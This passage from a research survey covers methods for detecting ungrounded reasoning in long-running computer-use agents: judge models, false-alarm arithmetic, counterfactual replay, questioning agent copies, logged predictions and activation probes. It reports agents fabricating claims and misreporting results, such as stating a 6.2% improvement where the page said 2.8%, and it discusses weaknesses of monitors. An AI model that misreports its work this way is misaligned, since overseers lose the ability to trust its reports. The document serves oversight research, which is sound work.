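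The hand-checked sample also shows that a correct answer is poor evidence of grounding. In 2WikiMultihopQA, another set of questions, 21.6% of the correctly answered runs contained fabricated claims. These runs were short, averaging fewer than four steps.

*HalluClear* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the errors of agents that work from screenshots into eight types. Four are errors of perception, in which the agent misjudges the state of the screen, or the existence, properties or position of something on it. The other four are errors of reasoning, in which the agent disregards an instruction, contradicts its context, reasons illogically or invents a fact. In one example, an agent tries to click a "back" arrow that is not on the screen. A failure counts as an error only if an expert with the same information could have avoided it.

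Jin and colleagues first tested candidate judges on examples that experts had labelled, counting an answer as correct if it matched any of the error types the experts had found. Gemini 3 was correct 81.4% of the time, Seed-1.8 68.8% and Qwen3-VL 60.0%. The choice of judge also affected the agents' results. Gemini 3 found errors in 54.5% of the responses from one agent, GUI-Owl-7B, while Seed-1.8 found them in 39.0%. The requests came from a pool that was especially likely to cause errors, so these figures don't measure error rates in ordinary use.

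HalluClear evaluates one response at a time, so it does not measure whether errors become more common over a run. It could also miss the false claim about the expense form, because if the agent had already returned to the home page, nothing on the current screen would contradict the claim.

### Finding the step that went wrong

A judge can instead read the whole run and name the step where it went wrong. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on this task with 693 runs, of which 443 had a wrong final answer. The correct response was the first step that, if corrected, would have led to the right answer. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, named that step in 41.1% of cases, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. The five commercial models averaged only 11.6% on errors in tool use, such as a missing call or a wrong argument.

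Judges did worse on longer runs. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 40.3% on runs of up to five steps to 23.9% on runs of 11 or more. Some decline is expected because a longer run has more steps to choose from. When GPT-5 received the run one step at a time and stopped at the first error it found, its overall accuracy rose from 32.7% to 42.7%, but it used more than three times as many tokens.

These results probably understate how well judges would do on typical runs of this length, because Liu and colleagues removed runs on which four models had agreed completely. The task is also hard for people, as annotators chose the same step in 77.9% of cases before discussing their disagreements. But the runs averaged only 7.6 steps, so the results are little evidence of how well judges would find an error at step 140.

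AgentHallu treats every run with a correct final answer as free of hallucination, so it misses ungrounded claims that did not make the answer wrong. It also records only the first decisive error. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) has annotators mark both the step that caused a computer-use agent to fail and the step where the agent first recognized the failure. The distance between these steps shows how long the agent worked without acknowledging its mistake, which is closer to what an overseer concerned about grounding wants to know.

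### Judges of complete computer-use runs

Most tests of judges for computer-use agents concern a single broad claim, that the agent completed its task. Researchers often report agreement between judges and people as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance, so a score of 1 means perfect agreement and a score of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

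The best recent result comes from *CUA-Universe* (2026), which covers agents that use both the screen and the command line in 16 applications. Wang, Gu and colleagues compared judges on phone tasks in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026). Rosset and colleagues tested their own judge, the Universal Verifier, on web tasks.

| Judge | Runs | Agreement with people | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
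| *CUA-Universe* | 960 | 97.0% | 0.94 |
| Best judge of phone tasks | 931 | 90.9% | about 0.82 |
| Universal Verifier, first set | 140 | 81% | 0.64 |
| Universal Verifier, second set | 106 | 88% | 0.58 |

The κ for phone tasks is estimated from the accuracy. The tasks and labelling rules differ, so the table can't be used to rank the judges. People also disagree with each other, which limits how well any judge can do. Annotators initially agreed on 88.4% of the phone runs, and the κ between two annotators on the Universal Verifier's second set was between 0.53 and 0.57.

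The Universal Verifier comes closest to checking individual claims. It writes its success criteria from the task alone, before reading the run, so that it cannot adapt them to what the agent did. It then picks out the screenshots most relevant to each criterion and scores the run twice, first from the agent's text and then with the screenshots. A difference between the two scores can reveal an unsupported claim. In one case, it caught an agent reporting a 6.2% improvement when the page the agent had read gave 2.8%.

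This judge accepted only 1% of the failed runs in the first set and 8% in the second, but it rejected nearly a third of the successful ones. An overseer who mainly wants to catch false claims of success might accept those wrongful rejections.

Wang and colleagues examined the 48 cases in which at least four of five judging methods gave the wrong answer with GPT-5-mini as the judge. In 12 of them, the judges relied too much on the last screenshot and missed evidence of success earlier in the run. That could easily happen with the expense form if the run ended on the home page. Providing 48 screenshots instead of only the last one raised accuracy by 2.4 to 7.0 percentage points, depending on the model.

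In another eight cases, the judges accepted a failed run because the screen looked right, and in seven the important change was not visible in any screenshot. That last problem requires a new observation rather than a closer reading of the record. In the expense example, the checker could open the list of submitted claims.

### Rare errors and false alarms

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if ungrounded steps are rare. Suppose a run of 200 steps contains four ungrounded steps, and a detector catches 80% of ungrounded steps but also flags 5% of sound ones. On average, it will correctly flag 3.2 steps and wrongly flag 9.8, leaving an overseer with 13 flags to review.

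If *π* is the share of steps that are ungrounded, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

precision = *πr* / [*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*]

Lowering the false-alarm rate makes a large difference.

| False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.2 | 9.8 | 25% |
| 1% | 3.2 | 2.0 | 62% |
| 0.1% | 3.2 | 0.2 | 94% |

With a false-alarm rate of 5%, a run with no ungrounded steps would get 10 flags, so the number of flags barely distinguishes it from the run with four ungrounded steps. Applying a second, independent detector of the same quality to the flagged steps would raise precision to 84%, but the two together would catch only 64% of the ungrounded steps. The gain in precision would be smaller if the detectors tended to make the same mistakes.

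Precision on a benchmark can be a poor guide to precision in use. StateMirror's precision of 0.940 comes from a set in which most actions were invalid. If only 2% were invalid, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 0.20. In live use, however, StateMirror issued 50 warnings over 3,829 actions, and 46 of the flagged actions then failed. The valid actions in the benchmark all looked like possible failures, so they were harder to classify than ordinary ones. To predict how a detector will perform, researchers need to measure its false alarms on ordinary steps.

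False alarms can also make grounding appear to decline. Suppose 2% of steps are ungrounded throughout a run, but the detector's false-alarm rate rises from 2% in the first 100 steps to 8% in the next 100. Flags would rise from about four to nine, although the agent had not changed. A study of how grounding changes over a run would therefore need a sample of late steps that people had independently confirmed as sound.

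### The limits of model and human reviewers

A detector's false-alarm rate could well change in this way, because model monitors also have to read long contexts. *Paranoid Monitors* reports that monitors' suspicion scores became unreliable in contexts longer than 30,000 tokens. Giving the monitor one claim and the few observations relevant to it would keep its input short, but whatever selects those observations can miss an important one.

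Human reviewers have to find rare targets over a long period, the conditions that produce the vigilance decrement. Rarity alone can cause them to miss ungrounded steps. If four of 200 steps (2%) are ungrounded, the observer from the earlier signal-detection example would make the fewest errors by reporting only about 30% of the ungrounded steps, or 1.2 on average. If the observer reviewed only the 13 steps that a detector had flagged, about a quarter of which are ungrounded, the same strategy would report about 75% of the ungrounded steps among them, or 2.4 on average. This assumes that the flagged steps are no harder to judge than the rest.

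People can also fill gaps in the evidence with what they expect. Rosset and colleagues had annotators judge web runs, then showed them the Universal Verifier's reasoning. The annotators changed 16.6% of their judgments about whether the task had succeeded, and 31 of the 34 changes were from success to failure. In one run, the agent listed services at a parcel pick-up point, but none of the screenshots showed those services. An annotator had accepted the list because the services sounded normal, and later described filling in gaps with "'likely true' background knowledge". Annotators may have made some of the other changes because they deferred to the verifier, not because they had missed errors.

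Newer models also write out less of their reasoning, which leaves fewer claims to check. An overseer can partly compensate by checking the assumptions behind each action. *CAST* (2026) does this for agents that call tools, using several models to check whether the information available at each step supports the action. If an agent closes the browser at step 140 without comment, a checker can still look for evidence that the website accepted the form. But the same action can follow from different beliefs. The agent may have closed the browser because it believed the form had gone through or because it had given up.

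## Detecting ungrounded reasoning by replaying and questioning the agent

The record can show that an agent closed its browser after a website accepted its expense claim, but not whether it would have done so if the website had not accepted the claim. To find out, an overseer has to intervene, for example by restoring the run to that step and changing what the agent sees, or by asking a copy of the agent what it believes. Software can also make the agent state a prediction before it acts, or read the model's internal signals.

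### Replaying a run with one action changed

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) used replay to test how well models diagnose failed runs. The agents refunded customers, handled product recalls and corrected stock records in a simulated back office. The simulation is deterministic, so the same actions always produce the same results. To restore a run to the state before a given step, the software repeats every recorded action before that step and checks that each observation matches the original byte for byte.

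A diagnosing model reads the failed run, chooses a step and proposes one replacement action. The software carries out that action, and the original agent continues alone. The software does this five times because the agent's choices are partly random. It also does five placebo runs, which use the agent's own action at that step instead. The score, called causal repair, is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate with the placebo.

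In one 44-step run, the agent failed because its email to a customer was missing required information. Replacing the email at step 43 with a better one led to success in five of five continuations, compared with one of five for the placebo. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund at step 42, and none of its continuations succeeded. With the original refund, three of five succeeded, presumably because the agent wrote a new email and sometimes included the required information. Without a placebo, a diagnosing model could get credit for such recoveries.

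Canale and Soulis tested 13 models on 62 failed runs that averaged 66 steps. Grok 4.7 scored highest, at 51.3 percentage points (95% interval 40 to 63), and the lowest score was 32.3. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, and there were five runs that no model repaired. GPT-6 Astra agreed most often with the other models about which step to change, but ranked eighth at repairing the runs. Agreement about where a run went wrong is therefore an imperfect guide to whether a diagnosis is useful.

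A successful repair does not show that the agent had ignored an observation. Of the 33 failures on tasks with images, 17 came from runs in which the agent never opened an image, so it had no image observation to ignore. These failures were easier to repair than the others because the replacement action only had to make the agent open one.

In the live version of the test, a supervising model receives the run so far, but not its outcome, before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email. It can replace one of these actions per run. The test ran five supervisors on the 62 failing runs and 25 runs that were going to succeed. The net score deducts 5 points for each intervention.

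| Supervisor | Gain on failing runs (points) | Interventions in successful runs | Net score, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 45.5 | 2 of 25 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.5 | 3 of 25 | 27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35.5 | 1 of 25 | 21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 32.9 | 8 of 25 | 19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30.6 | 3 of 25 | 18.1 |

GPT-6.1 Sol gained 45.2 points on the same failing runs when it diagnosed them afterwards, so it was significantly better at explaining failures than at preventing them. It tended to intervene early, and 81% of its interventions in failing runs made the agent read something. The agent still had to make the later decision and could repeat its mistake.

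Failing runs made up 71% of this test. If only 5% of runs were going to fail and Gemini 3.8 Flash intervened at the same rates, about six in ten of its interventions would interrupt runs that were going to succeed. Such interruptions did no measurable harm in this simulation, but they might elsewhere.

### Changing an observation instead of an action

The replacement test described earlier measures grounding by changing an observation. Replacing an action instead tests what would have fixed the run. *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026) also separates tests of a model's dependence on evidence from tests of an action's consequences.

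An overseer can add a control to the replacement test by also replaying each step with the original observation. In a hypothetical example, an overseer replays 60 early steps and 60 late steps, once with the original observation and once with a replacement, and records whether the agent's next action differs from the one in the original run.

| | Action changed, altered observation | Action changed, placebo | Dependence |
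|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps | 50 of 60 | 6 of 60 | 0.73 |
| Late steps | 30 of 60 | 6 of 60 | 0.40 |

The dependence is the difference between the two rates, which is 0.83 − 0.10 = 0.73 for the early steps. It also equals the average drop in the probability of the agent's original action when the replacement test alters the observation. Early in the run, that probability falls from 0.90 with the real observation to 0.17 with the altered one, also a drop of 0.73.

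The drop in dependence is 0.33, with a 95% interval of about 0.14 to 0.52 if the replays are independent. If the overseer had instead replayed 12 early and 12 late steps five times each, the interval would have been wider because replays of the same step tend to agree. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, it would have been about 0.00 to 0.66. Replaying many different steps therefore gives a more precise estimate than replaying a few steps many times.

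Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool State to Scientific Action*, made a similar comparison with agents that search for papers to check scientific claims. They gave the agents search scores computed on faulty graphics chips and compared these runs with two runs that used the correct scores. In one set of 382 comparisons, the faulty scores changed which documents the agent read in 3 cases. The two runs with correct scores differed from each other in 4 cases, so the faulty scores had no visible effect. This is not evidence that the agents neglected their observations, because an unchanged action is informative only if the altered observation should have changed it, and Yi and colleagues had not selected cases in which the faulty scores changed the search results.

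The timing of the change matters too. In another task, agents used a file of predictions to decide which drug candidates to test for heart safety, and faulty predictions changed 39 decisions. Correcting the file after the agent had read it did not change what the agent had observed, and it recovered none of those decisions. Yi and colleagues recovered all 39 by restoring the agent to its state before it read the file and supplying verified predictions.

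### Matching early and late observations

A late observation can have less effect because the agent already has the same information elsewhere in its context. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* reports that corrupting the list of elements a web agent could use on a page changed the agent's choice only when the list was its sole source. In half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same element before and could recover it from its action history. Such copies accumulate over a run, so dependence on the newest observation could fall without any loss of grounding. The overseer should therefore choose facts that appear nowhere else in the context, or change every copy.

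The early and late steps should also come from the same runs, because long runs tend to involve harder tasks. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026), a study of a game-playing program, suggests how to separate the effect of an observation from the effect of when it arrives. Researchers took observations from 20% and 80% of the way through each game, swapped the player's inventories between them, and evaluated all four combinations.

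An overseer of a language-model agent could take one observation from early in a task and one from late in it, and show the agent each of them after both a short history and a long one. If the same observation has less effect after the long history, its content cannot explain the difference. Each observation has to make sense at both points, so a routine event such as an expired login would work better than a detail specific to one stage of the task.

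The overseer could check whether the agent has good reason to discount a late observation by giving a fresh instance of the model an accurate summary of the established facts, followed by each version of the observation. If the fresh instance takes the same action either way, the agent's failure to change course is not a sign that it neglected the observation.

### Cost and environments that cannot be restored

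An overseer who records only the next action can replay the agent from its saved context without restoring the environment, so this test also works on runs that used live websites. The 240 replays in the invented example would process 24 million tokens if each context held 100,000. The saved context has to include the agent's earlier reasoning, which some hosted models keep hidden. The test also misses delayed reactions, such as when an agent clicks "Next" after an error and goes back only on the following step.

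Letting the agent continue takes more computation. The ReplayRCA study, including pilot runs, used about 66,000 model calls and 822 million input tokens. The agent also needs a copy of its environment that includes the memory of running programs, which common tools such as Docker cannot clone. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that shares unchanged memory between copies instead of duplicating it. The software reduced the time to copy a chip-design program's session from 86.5 seconds to 1.03.

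Copying an agent's computer doesn't copy the remote services the agent uses. *Planarian* (2026), a system for saving and restoring agents' environments, can isolate local files and processes, but it can copy a remote service only if that service supports copying. Without a separate copy, a restored agent could send a real email twice. Replays that continue past the next action therefore need a simulated service or a dedicated test account.

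Altering only the observation also causes a problem in longer continuations, because the agent may look again and find the original state. *SWE-Shift* (2026) avoids this in tests of coding agents by changing the environment itself, which keeps later observations consistent with the altered one. Its software saves the workspace and the agent's history, then resumes from that point twice, once with a relevant update applied and once without it.

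### Questioning a copy of the agent

Asking an agent a question during a run adds text to its context and may change what it does next. An overseer can avoid this by questioning a copy of the agent with the same context, then discarding the copy. The copy must not be able to use tools, or it might act on the environment instead of answering.

In the belief-inertia experiments, Wang and colleagues questioned agents before and after an observation arrived. An overseer could similarly ask a copy of the agent, "Has the website accepted the form?" before and after a new page loads. If the new page shows a rejection but the copy still answers yes, the agent has probably not taken in the page.

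The overseer needs to know the right answers. *TrajLong* (2026), a method for creating training data, automatically produces questions with known answers from the records of coding agents. It reconstructs each file's history, then generates questions about what the file contains or where its contents came from. For questions about contents, it cuts off the record before the agent next reads the file, so the answer is not available to copy. An overseer could use similar questions to check whether an agent still tracks the effects of its own edits late in a run.

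A correct answer can make the agent seem better grounded than it is, because the question directs the copy's attention to the relevant observation, like the request to look again in VisualSwap. The overseer should therefore compare the answer with the original agent's next action. If the copy says that the website rejected the form but the original agent closes the browser as if the form had been accepted, the agent could read the page but did not use the information on it.

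A wrong answer may also not mean that the agent missed something, because models do not always disclose what they have registered, as the questions to Mythos 5 suggested. An overseer learns only about the beliefs they think to ask about. A broad question such as "What changed on the last page?" is less leading than a yes-or-no question, but harder for a program to score.

### Predictions logged before the agent acts

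In Estimate-Verify-Update, the model can see a result before it writes what it expected. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) prevents this by having ordinary code maintain the agent's beliefs. The model can only submit proposals in a fixed format, such as a rule about what happens when it clicks a particular object. The code logs the model's prediction before the agent acts, compares it with the resulting change on the screen, and accepts the rule only if they match. The model cannot revise its prediction afterwards or finish a task by declaring it done.

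Arjmandi tested this design on interactive games from the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark and tried to separate two kinds of failure. An agent has lost commitment if it stops following its plan, and has lost reference if it attempts the planned action on the wrong object. One switch removed the stored plan, and another removed the reminders that linked each goal to the objects it concerned.

| Version of the agent | Rate of lost commitment | Rate of lost reference |
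|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| No goal reminders | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| No stored plan | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Neither | Undefined | Undefined |

The rates that could be calculated come from at most three runs per version, all on one game. One of the three runs without a stored plan produced no score. When both parts were missing, the agents never formed the hypotheses that the software uses to build a plan, so there was nothing to measure.

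The separation is also partly built into the design. In runs without a stored plan, the software still worked out the plan the complete agent would have followed but did not show it to the agent, which was therefore unlikely to follow it. Lost reference stayed at zero because code determined which object each action had hit and kept mistakes out of the agent's beliefs. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the two failures occur separately in ordinary agents.

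No agent completed a level in any of the 52 runs, which included runs of simpler agents for comparison. Checking beliefs this way may keep false ones out, but these runs provide no evidence that it helps an agent succeed.

The method also depends on what the agent predicts, and Arjmandi acknowledges that a wrong theory can pass a test that does not distinguish it from the right one. For the expense claim, "the page will change" might come true after 99% of accepted forms and 90% of rejected ones, so seeing the page change would favour acceptance by only 1.1 to 1. If a reference number appeared after 95% of accepted forms and 1% of rejected ones, seeing one would favour acceptance by 95 to 1. An overseer could require predictions like the one about the reference number before important actions, and flag any run in which the agent continues unchanged after its prediction fails.

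### Signals from inside the model

A model's activations are the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something from these numbers. They often measure a probe's performance by AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen bad step higher than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

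In the study of web agents, a probe predicted whether Qwen2.5-7B would try to use an element that was not on the page, before the model had written anything (AUC 0.80). The probe became much less accurate when only the format of the element list changed. A program could also catch attempts to use a missing element by looking up the chosen element in the list, much as StateMirror checks whether a file exists, so probes would be more useful for errors that code cannot check.

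In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) trained probes to detect incorrect tool calls by three models. In ordinary runs, the probes had AUCs of 0.62 to 0.70. The models' uncertainty about the call's tokens, which can be measured without a probe, detected errors at least as well, with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.80. *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (2026) reports accuracies of 72.7% to 86.4% for a similar detector, but accuracy and AUC can't be compared directly.

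Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Actionable Hallucination Detection*, looked for details in tool calls that the user did not supply, such as an invented flight date. They trained a small add-on to the agent's model to identify the unsupported detail, and compared it with a plain probe. The table shows how well several detectors worked after the task or the conditions changed.

| Detector | Model | AUC, original setting | AUC, changed setting |
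|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for wrong tool calls | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.70 | 0.43 (attack on the agent's instructions) |
| Probe for unsupported details | Qwen3-4B | 0.78 | 0.62 (new tasks) |
| Add-on for unsupported details | Qwen3-4B | 0.97 | 0.93 (new tasks) |
| Add-on for unsupported details | Llama-xLAM-2-8B | 0.93 | 0.65 (new tasks) |

The add-on transferred well with one model and poorly with the other. Even at its best, it caught only 38.7% of the unsupported details in Qwen3-4B's calls when false alarms were limited to 1%. In a run of 200 steps with four ungrounded ones, a detector with those rates would correctly flag about 1.5 steps and wrongly flag about two. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh measured grounding in the user's words, not in tool results, so their figures do not measure how well the add-on would detect neglected observations.

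A high AUC can also reflect the difficulty of the task more than the state of the run. Suppose an agent solves one task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor that rates every attempt at the second task as riskier, without reading any of the runs, has an AUC of 0.90 over all 20. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) removed this advantage by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task. Probes applied during the first ten turns then had average AUCs of only about 0.51. Stopping unpromising runs early would become worthwhile at an estimated AUC of 0.84 to 0.93.

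The same study found that activations encode the length of a trajectory almost perfectly. If most ungrounded steps in the training data come late, a probe could learn to recognize late steps instead of ungrounded ones. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare grounded and ungrounded steps at the same point in runs of the same task.

An overseer can also examine attention while the model runs. *ATTNSR* (2026) uses attention to earlier actions and observations to assign rewards in training, but treats it as a rough guide to relevance, not evidence of cause. If a model's weights are not public, an overseer could pass the text through a different, open model. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) does this for answers based on documents, and one of its signals is whether attention to the source declines over the course of the answer. This measures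 the second model's attention, which may differ from the agent's. None of these studies tested whether a detector can identify late steps in which the agent ignores the newest observation.

### Which methods suit live use

| Method | What it requires | Use during a run |
|---|---|---|
| Altered observation, next action only | The saved context and many model calls | Before rare, important actions |
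| Altered observation, full continuation | A restorable environment and much more time | Impractical for most runs |
| Question to a copy | The context, one more model call and a known answer | At selected steps |
| Logged prediction | Software that enforces it and a result that code can check | At every suitable step |
| Probe or attention signal | Model weights and, for a probe, labelled steps from similar runs | At every step, with little delay |

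Internal signals add little delay because the software can read them while the agent is running. *The cognitive companion* (2026), for example, describes a probe that reuses the agent's computation instead of calling a second model. But a probe may fail when the tasks or the software change, and its score does not show what is wrong. A person can check logged predictions and the answers a copy of the agent gives to questions, and neither method requires access to the weights.

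Replay is most useful for testing the faster methods. An overseer could replay a sample of steps with altered observations to find which steps didn't depend on what the agent saw, then measure how many of those a probe or question had flagged. Measuring this separately for early and late steps would also show whether the detector became less reliable as runs grew longer.
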